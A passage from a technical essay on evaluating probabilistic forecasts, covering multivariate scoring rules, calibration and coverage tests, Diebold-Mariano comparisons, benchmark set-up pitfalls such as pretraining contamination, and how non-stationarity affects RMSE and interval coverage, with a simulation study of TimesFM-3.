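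The energy score also reacted weakly in Yi and Seo's weather forecasts, where removing the correlations worsened it by less than 1%. The logarithmic score of the joint distribution worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 units, which means that the forecast with correlations typically gave the observed outcome 10 to 100 times the probability density. In another comparison, they changed only how the model represents the two pressures. This improved the CRPS of the pressure difference by 40% to 67%, depending on the horizon, but the average energy score by only 0.26%.

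Better correlations do not improve every forecast that depends on several variables. For a rare combination of hot and dry weather, replacing the learned correlations with simpler ones slightly improved the probability forecasts at lead times of 6 hours or more.

### Many variables and few outcomes

Strict propriety concerns averages over unlimited data. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often common scores detect a wrong forecast in tests of realistic size. They introduced 19 kinds of error into known distributions and made each error just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the detection rates of three other scores for some of these errors, averaged over different numbers of variables and using the most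 favourable number of forecast samples.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS, averaged over variables | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high for every variable | 77% | 83% | 10% |
| Spread too small for every variable | 45% | 61% | 78% |
| Equal correlations between all variables, missing from forecast | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| Correlations within pairs of variables, missing from forecast | 8% | 11% | 21% |
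| One component of a mixture missing | 9% | 10% | 8% |

A score that carried no information would detect errors about 5% of the time. The CRPS is close to that rate for every dependence error, as expected. The energy and variogram scores do better but remain far below 80%, and Marcotte and colleagues estimate that they would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations, detected the two kinds of missing correlation 51% and 38% of the time. Those rates overstate its general performance because the data were normal, which suits this score. It also requires more forecast samples than variables.

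The logarithmic score itself is often unavailable, because many models that generate paths cannot compute the probability density of an outcome.

These results do not imply that the energy score always fails in high dimensions. Marcotte and colleagues scaled each error to what the logarithmic score can barely detect, which makes the errors subtle. They also fitted a model to solar power data with 9,864 values per forecast, treated it as the truth, and introduced larger errors. They measured the harm as lost profit for an operator who decides which plants to run and how much power to promise:

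| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

With 30 outcomes and 100 samples per forecast, the energy and variogram scores always detected the missing correlations but mostly failed to detect the added constant, which cost the operator more than twice as much. No single score detected all three errors reliably.

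Standard benchmarks have much less data than this. In the research that Marcotte and colleagues reviewed, the usual electricity test has 8,880 values per forecast and 7 forecast origins, and the usual exchange-rate test has 240 values and 5 origins. The electricity data contain 5,790 time points, so testers could use many more origins. Marcotte and colleagues recommend using more origins and more sampled paths, and checking in simulation whether the chosen score can detect the errors that matter for the application.

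### The CRPS of the sum

To avoid scoring thousands of dimensions, many machine learning studies add up the variables in each sampled forecast, add up the outcomes, and compute the CRPS of the total (CRPS-Sum). This is a good score for someone who needs only the total. As a score for the whole joint distribution, it is proper but not strictly proper, and *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can be very misleading.

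One study compared two trivial forecasters with GP-Copula, a leading neural model at the time, on the exchange rates of eight currencies. The first forecasts every currency as the average of all eight latest values, plus a little noise. The second forecasts each currency as its own latest value, plus a little noise.

| Forecaster | CRPS of the sum | CRPS, averaged over currencies | Energy score |
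|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Average of all latest values | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's latest value | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial forecaster is wrong about every currency, with a CRPS 48 times GP-Copula's. But it predicts the average of the eight latest values for each currency, and those eight predictions add up to the sum of the latest values, so its forecast of the total is a sensible last-value forecast. The second trivial forecaster beats GP-Copula on all three scores. That is a problem with the model or the benchmark rather than with CRPS-Sum, and it is consistent with last-value forecasts being generally hard to beat on series that resemble random walks.

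Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-Sum reacts strongly to a wrong correlation when the true correlation is negative, and hardly at all when it is positive. This is because the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ for two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Forecasting a correlation of −0.6 when the truth is −0.8 doubles the forecast variance of the sum, from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas forecasting 0.6 when the truth is 0.8 lowers it by only 11%, from 3.6 to 3.2. With a correlation of −1, the sum is constant and carries no information about either variable.

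For the pair x and y at 12 steps, treating the joint forecaster's errors as independent raises the CRPS of the sum by 2% and the CRPS of the difference by 121%. A tester who knows which combination matters should therefore score that combination directly, in addition to computing the CRPS of each variable.

### Calibration checks for paths and vectors

The PIT histogram described earlier also extends to several values. For a forecast made of sampled paths, the tester reduces each path to a single number, does the same for the outcome, and records the outcome's rank among the samples. A calibrated forecast again gives a flat histogram of these ranks. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that the tester can reduce the paths with almost any function, and so can choose one to suit each question. They suggest the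 average of the path's values to check its level, the variance to check their spread, and the typical squared difference between neighbouring values, divided by that variance, to check dependence.

They tried these functions on simulated forecasts of 10 correlated values, with errors in the mean, the spread or the correlation. Each function produced a clearly uneven histogram for the error it was designed to find. With the energy score as the reducing function, the histograms had nearly the same shape for almost every error. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) uses scores this way to build formal tests, for which the histogram's shape matters less.

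For x and y, the natural function to use is the gap between them. If a forecaster uses the right spreads but treats the errors as independent, 79% of the observed gaps fall in the middle fifth of the histogram instead of 20%.

Another common check for normal forecasts compares the average squared Mahalanobis distance with the number of variables. This distance measures how far the outcome lies from the forecast mean, allowing for the stated variances and correlations. Yi and Seo use the check to correct the overall size of their forecast uncertainty, but it is less useful here because it can miss errors in the correlation. The independent forecast of x and y leaves out the correlation, yet its average is exactly 2, the ideal value.

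Allen and colleagues also propose a running test for calibration faults that change over time. With 20 sampled paths, the outcome can have any of 21 ranks, each with probability 1/21 if the forecast is calibrated. At each new outcome, the tester uses earlier ranks to estimate the probability of the observed rank, multiplies that estimate by 21, and multiplies a running product by the result. The product tends to grow if the ranks are predictably uneven. The tester can declare the forecast miscalibrated as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on.

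## How much of a measured difference is noise or set-up

Every model's RMSE and coverage would be different on another stretch of test data. How much they would change depends on the number of independent forecasts, which is often far smaller than the number of recorded errors.

### Errors that share shocks

Two 24-step forecasts of a random walk made one step apart share 23 of their 24 shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation falls by 1/24 with each further step between the origins and reaches zero when they are 24 steps apart. Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, point out that even a well-specified model's h-step errors are correlated across up to h − 1 neighbouring origins.

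For the random walk, the average squared error of 1,000 consecutive 24-step forecasts is as precise as the average of about 62 independent ones. The RMSE therefore has a standard error of about 9% of its value, compared with 2% for 1,000 one-step forecasts. In the artificial series, where the effects of old shocks fade, 1,000 forecasts at 24 steps are equivalent to about 110 independent ones.

Spacing out the origins reduces the overlap. With Neupane's weekly origins, forecasts up to seven days ahead don't overlap, but a 30-day forecast still shares shocks with those from the next four origins.

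### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out its steps:

1. At each of the T origins, subtract model B's loss from model A's. The loss can be the squared error or any other score, such as the CRPS.
2. Average these loss differences to get d̄.
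3. Estimate their long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍h−1₎), where γⱼ is the covariance between loss differences j origins apart.
4. Compute the statistic √T × d̄ / ω. If the models are equally accurate, it is roughly standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The covariances in step 3 allow for overlap. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that distance.

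Take the long-run-mean and informed forecasters on the artificial series, six steps ahead, over 100 consecutive origins. The expected difference between their squared errors is 1.486, as calculated earlier. The table shows the statistic that this difference gives under three versions of the variance, using the true covariances:

| Covariances included | Long-run variance | Standard error of d̄ | Statistic |
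|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.52 | 2.87 |
| Up to 5 origins apart (h − 1) | 176 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| All | 256 | 1.60 | 0.93 |

Ignoring the overlap would make the difference look significant. The h − 1 rule corrects most of this mistake, but the long-run-mean forecaster is not optimal, so its errors stay correlated beyond h − 1 lags. With the full variance, the expected statistic reaches 1.96 only at about 450 origins, even though one forecaster's squared error is 39% higher than the other's.

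The test is also too ready to find differences in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's 1997 correction multiplies the statistic by

√( (T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T )

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 origins, the factor is 0.94 at six steps and 0.76 at 24. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares inflation forecasts from machine learning with those from a classical economic model, applies both the h − 1 rule and this correction to samples of just over 200 observations.

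With very few forecasts, the estimated variance can come out negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations of six-step-ahead forecasts, this happened in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples of eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which counts every such case as a significant difference. Harvey and colleagues recommend a variant by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses a variance estimate that cannot be negative and adjusts the critical values to match.

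A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two sets of neural networks with the last-value forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The last-value forecast had slightly lower error, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.15 and 1.35). According to the paper, the test set is too small to reveal any meaningful difference.

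### Models that contain each other

The test has a different problem when the models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. Comparing a model's RMSE with and without the other series as input, as an earlier section suggested, is an example.

If the other series has no predictive value, its true coefficients are zero, and with known parameters the two models would make identical forecasts. The loss difference would be zero at every origin, with zero variance. In practice, the parameters are estimated, so both the average difference and its standard error are small numbers produced by estimation error. Clark and McCracken show that the ratio of the two does not generally follow a normal distribution. For direct forecasts several steps ahead, its distribution also depends on unknown features of the data. The larger model is at a disadvantage because it has to estimate coefficients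 that should be zero.

Clark and McCracken obtained reliable critical values by simulating many datasets in which the extra variable is useless, and used them to find that the share of factory capacity in use helps to predict US core inflation. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, 2024) instead add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so testers need not check beforehand whether the models overlap.

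### Testing all horizons together

If two models are equally accurate at every horizon, testing 23 horizons separately at the 5% level still produces about one false positive on average. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) replaces the separate tests with two joint tests.

The uniform test checks whether one model is better at every horizon. It computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic at each horizon and keeps the smallest. The average test checks whether one model has a lower weighted average loss across the horizons, so better forecasts at some horizons can make up for worse ones at others. The tester chooses the weights, which raises the same questions as pooling squared errors.

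Both tests take their critical values from a block bootstrap, which builds artificial samples by drawing runs of consecutive origins from the real sample. This preserves the correlation between neighbouring origins and between horizons. The smallest of many noisy statistics is often below zero, so the uniform test's critical value can be negative. A model can therefore pass the test despite doing slightly worse at one horizon in the sample.

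Quaedvlieg applied the tests to the 170 US economic series on which Marcellino and colleagues had compared iterated and direct forecasts, with horizons of 2 to 24 months. Results at single horizons were erratic. For models with four past values, iterated forecasts were significantly better on almost 50% of the series at 19 months but on only about 30% at 20 months. Over the full range of horizons, iterated forecasts were better on about 20% of the series by the uniform test and on 50% to 70% by the average test. On one series, iterated forecasts were better at every horizon except the last, and although the difference was significant at only four horizons, they were superior by both joint tests.

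In simulations where a model was worse at one horizon and better at the others, the uniform test wrongly indicated that it was uniformly better in up to 20% of samples when the differences were small. Adding horizons can also make the tests less likely to detect a real difference. If the noise in the loss differences grows with the horizon but their average does not, testing 20 horizons gives less than half the detection rate of testing one.

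### The sampling error of coverage

If n forecasts are independent and the true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/n). This is 4.2 percentage points for 50 forecasts and 1.3 points for 500. Measured coverage of 84% is therefore weak evidence of a fault with 50 forecasts but strong evidence with 500.

Overlap between forecast windows makes hits and misses correlated, as it does squared errors. When a perfectly calibrated 90% interval for a random walk 24 steps ahead misses, the interval from the next origin also misses about three times in four. Coverage over 500 consecutive origins then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, slightly larger than it would be for 50 independent forecasts. Pooling variables reduces this error less than the number of variables suggests, because variables can be correlated, as when a heatwave raises electricity use in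 many homes at once.

Kupiec's test, from 1995, checks whether the overall miss rate is right. It compares the likelihood of the observed hits and misses at the nominal rate with their likelihood at the observed rate. For 90% intervals, the statistic is

2 × [ hits × ln(observed coverage/0.9) + misses × ln(observed miss rate/0.1) ]

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 50 forecasts, intervals pass the test if they miss two to nine times, which is a coverage of 82% to 96%. Intervals whose true coverage is 85% fail it only about 21% of the time.

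Christoffersen's test adds a check for whether misses cluster. It estimates one miss rate after a hit and another after a miss, and compares their likelihood with that of a single rate. The threshold for this statistic is again 3.84, and the threshold for its sum with Kupiec's is 5.99. Suppose the long-run-mean forecaster issues 500 one-step 90% intervals and misses 50 times, with 32 of the misses directly after another miss. Kupiec's statistic is 0 because the overall miss rate is exactly 10%, but the clustering statistic is about 109.

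Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests both assume independent hits. When forecasts overlap, misses cluster even if the intervals are perfect, so Christoffersen's test tends to reject them. Kupiec's test treats 500 overlapping forecasts as 500 independent ones, and in the random-walk example it rejects perfect 24-step intervals roughly half the time instead of 5%. Keeping only every 24th origin makes the tests valid but leaves 20 forecasts, which gives coverage a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A more efficient method is to keep all the origins and calculate the standard error of coverage from a long-run variance, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

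### Comparing two interval models

Testers can apply the Diebold-Mariano test to interval scores, but it becomes misleading when misses are rare. Suppose two models produce nominal 99% intervals, but model A's have a true coverage of 97%, while model B's are wider and do cover 99%. For normal errors, model A's expected interval score is about 12% worse. Yet in 50 independent forecasts, there is a 22% chance that neither model misses. The scores then equal the interval widths, and if these are constant, the loss difference has no variance and the test favours model A with apparent certainty. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when few misses are expected, every valid test has almost no power, so the extra detections of the Diebold-Mariano test are errors.

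Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage*, compare models by conditional coverage. For each forecast, they estimate the probability that the outcome falls inside the interval, given the variables used by all the competing models. They subtract the nominal level, apply a loss such as the square, and test which model has the lower average loss.

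Their application forecasts the lower quantiles of US economic growth, for which the usual benchmark uses an index of financial conditions. No competing model beat the benchmark on quarterly GDP, but some did on monthly industrial production at a one-quarter horizon. The authors attribute the difference to the larger sample, so the GDP result may reflect a lack of data rather than the quality of the benchmark.

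### The length of the input window

Significance tests measure sampling noise. They do not detect differences in set-up, which can change a ranking however long the test period is.

Neural forecasting models read a fixed number of past values, called the input or lookback window, and many studies set it to 96 for every model. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice of window can reverse rankings. With a window of 96 on weather data, the version of Crossformer that uses links between variables beat the corresponding version of TimeMixer, but with a window of 336 it lost.

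The study then used validation data to choose the window for each model, dataset and horizon from five lengths between 96 and 720. Models that treat each variable separately did best with 96 in only 11% of cases, and usually did best with 336 or 720. Models that combine variables did best with 96 or 192 in 55% of cases. A fixed window of 96 therefore favours models that combine variables. With tuned windows, the versions that treat variables separately did better in 21 of 28 comparisons on the standard benchmark datasets.

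That result also depends on the data. On six simulated physical and biological systems whose variables strongly influence one another, the versions that combine variables did better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

### Dropped test batches

Testers often process forecasts in batches to save time, and some widely copied code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, show the effect on ETTh2, a set of hourly electricity-transformer measurements. With a test series of 2,880 hours and a horizon of 336, there are 2,545 forecasts. The table gives the average errors of three neural models:

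| Batch size | Forecasts dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer has the lowest error when the test includes every forecast, but PatchTST has the lowest at batch sizes of 64 and above. The dropped forecasts always come from the end of the test period, which is unusually hard to forecast here. If the batch size affects only the testing, PatchTST does worst on the last 497 forecasts, where its error averages 0.72 and FEDformer's averages 0.57.

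### Test data seen in pretraining

Foundation models add a further problem, because their developers draw training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Australian electricity demand, for example, served as pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Archives also rename, rescale and resample datasets, which makes overlaps hard to find.

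Even without overlaps, the choice of test sets can change which model looks best. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Roque and co-authors in which 46% of the models compared came out best on some selection of four datasets.

A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period. In one experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast ridership on the Madrid metro without training on metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it. Almost all the training series were closely related to the target, so this is close to a worst case. In a more diluted test that Meyer and colleagues ran, a small model forecast the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. Extending seven other stock indices among its 484 training series through 2020 reduced its error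 up to the start of May from about 217 to 190, and made no difference afterwards.

Estimates of how much test-data contamination affects the scores of released models vary. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) reports that the original Moirai, whose training data included some of the benchmark's test data, scored better on most of the affected datasets than a version retrained without that data, especially at long horizons. But the two versions had different training collections, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

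*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compares Chronos's forecasts for US rain gauges whose records it trained on with its forecasts for neighbouring gauges in the same network that it did not train on. The gauges it had trained on were slightly harder for it to forecast. After an adjustment for difficulty, any advantage from training on them was at most 5% to 6% of the model's loss. The study could reliably detect only effects of 11.5% or more, and it covers one model family and one variable.

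Yang and colleagues also added copies of series to the training data of six models and trained them further. Exact copies gave Moirai no detectable advantage, but gave the other models one after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. They estimate that Chronos's original training included any given 576-day stretch of a gauge's record about 0.002 times on average, which would explain the small effect. The TimesFM models also benefited from near-copies and from blends with other series, so removing only exact duplicates would not eliminate their advantage.

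Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. This is fair to all the models, but it prevents comparing one model's scores on old and new data. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same type of gauge. The gap was about twice the difference they were trying to measure.

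Test data from after the models' training period are also scarce. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated most of their test series to avoid contamination, and added 101 economic series observed after the models' documented training data ended. On those 101 series, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly. Ebrahim and colleagues had planned to use the Diebold-Mariano test on real data but dropped it because it had no power with three forecast origins per series.

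## How non-stationarity shows up in RMSE and in coverage

RMSE and coverage are averages over a test period, so they describe it well only if the forecast errors behave similarly throughout, which they often don't when the series is non-stationary. A level shift, a change in variance and a random walk mistaken for a stationary series each affect the two measures differently.

### Level shifts

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 one-step forecasts whose errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and issues correct 90% intervals. During the test, the level of the series jumps by 10, and the forecaster takes five steps to adjust, so five errors shift by 10. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 10² = 6, and the RMSE from 1.00 to 2.45. The intervals miss those five outcomes but cover 90% of the other 95, so coverage falls only from 90% to 85.5%.

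RMSE depends on both the size of the displacement and the number of displaced errors. Coverage stops reacting to size once an interval is certain to miss:

| Errors displaced, out of 100 | Displacement | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.10 | 87% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.73 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.45 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 11.2 | 85.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.73 | 63% |

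An RMSE of 1.73 can come from a large shift that lasts five steps or a small one that lasts half the test. Coverage distinguishes the two cases, because it is 85.5% with the short shift and 63% with the long one. But coverage alone is weak evidence of a short shift, because 15 misses in 100 independent forecasts pass Kupiec's test.

A jump also affects more forecasts at longer horizons. If the tester uses every time point as an origin, a single jump displaces one error at horizon 1 but 24 errors at horizon 24, because 24 forecasts start before the jump and end after it. For the last-value forecaster on the artificial series, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise, with intervals that match its error distribution, one jump of 10 during 100 forecasts lowers coverage to 89% at one step and 70% at 24 steps. The larger drop at 24 steps comes from one event that nobody could have forecast, so it isn't evidence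 of a serious fault in the forecaster.

For forecasts made after the jump, the result depends on whether the model adapts. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, traces the forecast bias that breaks cause to shifts in constants such as a series' mean. His mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus their squared bias. The informed forecaster of the artificial series assumes a mean of 0. If the mean is now 10, every forecast pulls back towards the old mean, and the bias at horizon h is 10 × (1 − 0.9^h):

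| Horizon | Informed RMSE before the shift | Informed RMSE after | Coverage of its 90% intervals after | With intercept correction, RMSE | Last value, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 74% | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 5.07 | 22% | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| 24 | 2.29 | 9.48 | 1% | 4.71 | 3.11 |

The last-value forecaster doesn't estimate a mean, so its RMSE is the same before and after the shift. Hendry recommends such forecasts, which are based on the changes in a series, as protection against shifts. His other remedy is intercept correction, which adds the model's recent errors to its forecasts. The version in the table adds the average of the last five errors, all from after the shift, at each step. This removes the bias but introduces the noise in those five errors, so if no shift had happened, the RMSE at 24 steps would be 4.71 instead of 2.29.

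Modellers often add a term to explain a past shock, such as an oil crisis or an earthquake. Hendry also warns that this makes the past look more predictable than the future will be, so the model's error variance is too low. Intervals based on that variance will be too narrow when the next shock arrives.

### Errors scaled by old data

A level shift can distort the training-data yardsticks that put series on a common scale, even when the forecasts are good.

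One of the processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulate in their study of TimesFM-3 has noise with standard deviation 2 around a slowly drifting level, and the level jumps by 20 at 70% of the way through the training data. The jump enlarges each yardstick, which makes the same forecast errors look smaller:

| Yardstick from the training data | Errors look smaller by, with 24 observations | With 200 observations |
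|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error of the last-value forecast (MASE) | 25% | 4% |
| Root mean squared error of the last-value forecast (RMSSE) | 43% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of the series | 76% | 64% |

The jump causes only one large error in the last-value forecast, so a longer record dilutes its effect. The standard deviation includes the gap between the old and new levels as if it were ordinary variation, and a longer record does little to reduce this effect if the break stays in the same relative place.

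A change after the training period has the opposite effect, as with the home that stood empty during training. If the noise triples when the test begins, even the best possible forecasts have a scaled RMSE of 3.

Either way, the distortion changes the series' weight in an average. Dividing by the error of a simple forecast at the same origins and horizons avoids most of the problem, since the same conditions affect both the simple forecast and the model.

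Short seasonal records add random error. With 24 monthly observations, the seasonal yardstick is calculated from 12 differences, and in the simulated seasonal series it typically varied by about a third from one series to the next.

### Changes in variance

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 half the time and 2 the other half, and the point forecast is always the conditional mean. One forecaster uses the pooled variance, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, to build a constant interval with half-width 1.645 × √2.5 = 2.60. A second forecaster knows the current variance and uses half-widths of 1.645 in calm periods and 3.29 in volatile ones.

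| | Calm periods | Volatile periods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of both forecasters | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Coverage, constant width | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Coverage, width follows the variance | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Interval score, constant width | 5.3 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Interval score, width follows the variance | 4.1 | 8.3 | 6.2 |

The two forecasters have the same RMSE and overall coverage, but their interval scores differ. Coverage by period also distinguishes them, if the tester knows where the periods begin and end.

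The constant interval's 90% coverage also depends on the mix of periods. If the next test period is entirely volatile, coverage falls to 81% and RMSE rises to 2.00, even though the forecaster has changed nothing. Someone comparing RMSE between the two test periods might wrongly conclude that the point forecasts have got worse.

### A random walk mistaken for a stationary series

A random walk often looks stationary in a small sample. A forecaster might then use the last value, which is the best point forecast, but take interval widths from a fitted stationary model whose uncertainty levels off as in the artificial series.

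| Horizon | RMSE (the lowest possible) | Half-width issued | Correct half-width | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 6 | 2.45 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 81% |
| 24 | 4.90 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 56% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.8 | 16.4 | 29% |

RMSE does not reveal the mistake here, because no forecaster could have a lower RMSE. Coverage reveals it, but only at horizons long enough for the two half-widths to differ noticeably.

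If the forecaster also pulls the point forecasts towards a mean that doesn't exist, both RMSE and coverage get worse. When the walk is 10 away from the assumed mean, the RMSE at 24 steps is 10.4, more than twice the lowest possible, and coverage is 13%.

The reverse mistake is to forecast the artificial series as a random walk, which makes the intervals keep widening when they should level off. At 24 steps they are 16.1 wide, compared with 7.5 for the informed forecaster, and cover 99% of outcomes. The RMSE is 3.11 instead of 2.29. Coverage that falls with the horizon therefore suggests that the model underestimates how far the series can wander, and coverage that rises towards 100% suggests an overestimate.

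### The TimesFM-3 simulation study

Researchers rarely know which kind of change a real series contains, so Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from nine known processes, including a level shift, changing variance and growth that levels off. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the processes, methods and measures before making any forecasts.

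TimesFM-3's widest interval has a nominal level of 80%. Averaged over the nine processes, its coverage was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every length, but it ranged from 58.3% to 92.1% across the 36 combinations of process and length. AutoARIMA, which automatically selects and fits a classical autoregressive model, also had large coverage errors that partly cancelled in the average. The table averages over the four lengths. Its interval scores are scaled by each series' training data, so they are comparable only within a row. Lower scores are better.

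| Process | TimesFM-3 coverage | AutoARIMA coverage | TimesFM-3 interval score | AutoARIMA interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary autoregression | 82% | 78% | 6.05 | 6.36 |
| Stationary, with correlated shocks | 82% | 77% | 6.86 | 6.98 |
| Accumulating shocks with upward drift | 70% | 71% | 21.24 | 22.03 |
| Seasonal pattern that drifts | 85% | 76% | 5.69 | 5.65 |
| Changing trend and season | 82% | 72% | 3.98 | 4.29 |
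| Level shift in the history | 86% | 99% | 4.55 | 7.53 |
| Growth that saturates | 85% | 83% | 4.55 | 5.17 |
| Intermittent demand | 82% | 84% | 3.54 | 4.40 |
| Autoregression with changing variance | 81% | 76% | 5.67 | 5.82 |

Both methods have their lowest coverage on the process with accumulating shocks, which is the closest of the nine to a random walk. AutoARIMA's search includes the true model for this process, but it has to choose the model and estimate its parameters from short records, and its intervals probably leave out much of the resulting uncertainty.

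The classical methods' coverage is too high under the level shift because the shift happens before the forecast origin. The jump is 10 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the classical methods include it in their estimate of ordinary variation. Their intervals are therefore very wide and cover 96.6% to 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals are about half as wide, cover 82.8% to 88.9%, and have the best interval score at every length. The point forecasts differ much less. With 200 observations, AutoARIMA's MASE is 0.833 and TimesFM-3's is 0.844, so comparing only point forecasts would miss most of the difference between the methods.

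TimesFM-3's main strength in point accuracy is that its error is never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while each classical method has at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one combination. TimesFM-3 also has the lowest MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations. The worst classical failures come from seasonal series with only 24 monthly observations, where the automatic methods fall back on non-seasonal models. Without those series, AutoARIMA's worst ratio is 1.62. On the drifting seasonal pattern with at least four seasonal cycles, AutoARIMA's error is 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. The other four foundation models in the study had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so TimesFM-3's consistency does not extend to foundation models in general.

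It does not extend to long horizons either. Ebrahim and colleagues generated the processes again with 48 steps to forecast. On the saturating series with 200 observations, growth has already levelled off near 200 when the forecast begins. All three foundation models tested at this length forecast a decline:

| Method | Average forecast at step 48 (the series stays near 200) | MASE over 48 steps |
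|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| AutoARIMA | not given | 2.51 |
| Last value | not given | 1.11 |

TimesFM-3's forecast ends 72 units too low, on a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 3. The study could not establish why. AutoARIMA also has the smaller worst-case error across the other processes at steps 25 to 48, at 1.41 times the best, compared with 1.80 times for TimesFM-3.

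This failure barely affects average coverage. TimesFM-3's coverage over all 36 combinations falls from 78.8% at steps 1 to 12 to 76.0% at steps 25 to 48, while AutoARIMA's falls from 76.0% to 72.0%. Even if TimesFM-3's intervals missed every outcome on the saturating series with 200 observations, its average would fall by only about two points, because that series is one of 36 combinations.

When the processes' parameters were also drawn at random, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to about 1.5. On the 101 economic series described earlier, where the methods did not differ significantly, TimesFM-3's average MASE was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for AutoARIMA. A few series raised its average because it extended a recent movement far beyond what followed, for example after the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

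### Rolling coverage

Outside a simulation, the tester usually doesn't know when conditions changed. Rolling coverage is the share of outcomes inside their intervals over a moving window, such as the latest 100 forecasts. In the first example, if the five displaced errors are consecutive, a window of 20 forecasts containing all five has 67.5% coverage, compared with 85.5% over the whole test.

Coverage measured over a short window responds quickly to change but is noisy. Even with independent forecasts, when true coverage is 90%, the standard error of measured coverage is 6.7 percentage points over a window of 20 and 3 over a window of 100. For split conformal intervals on dependent data, *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) derives the distribution of measured coverage and a standard error computed from blocks of neighbouring forecasts.

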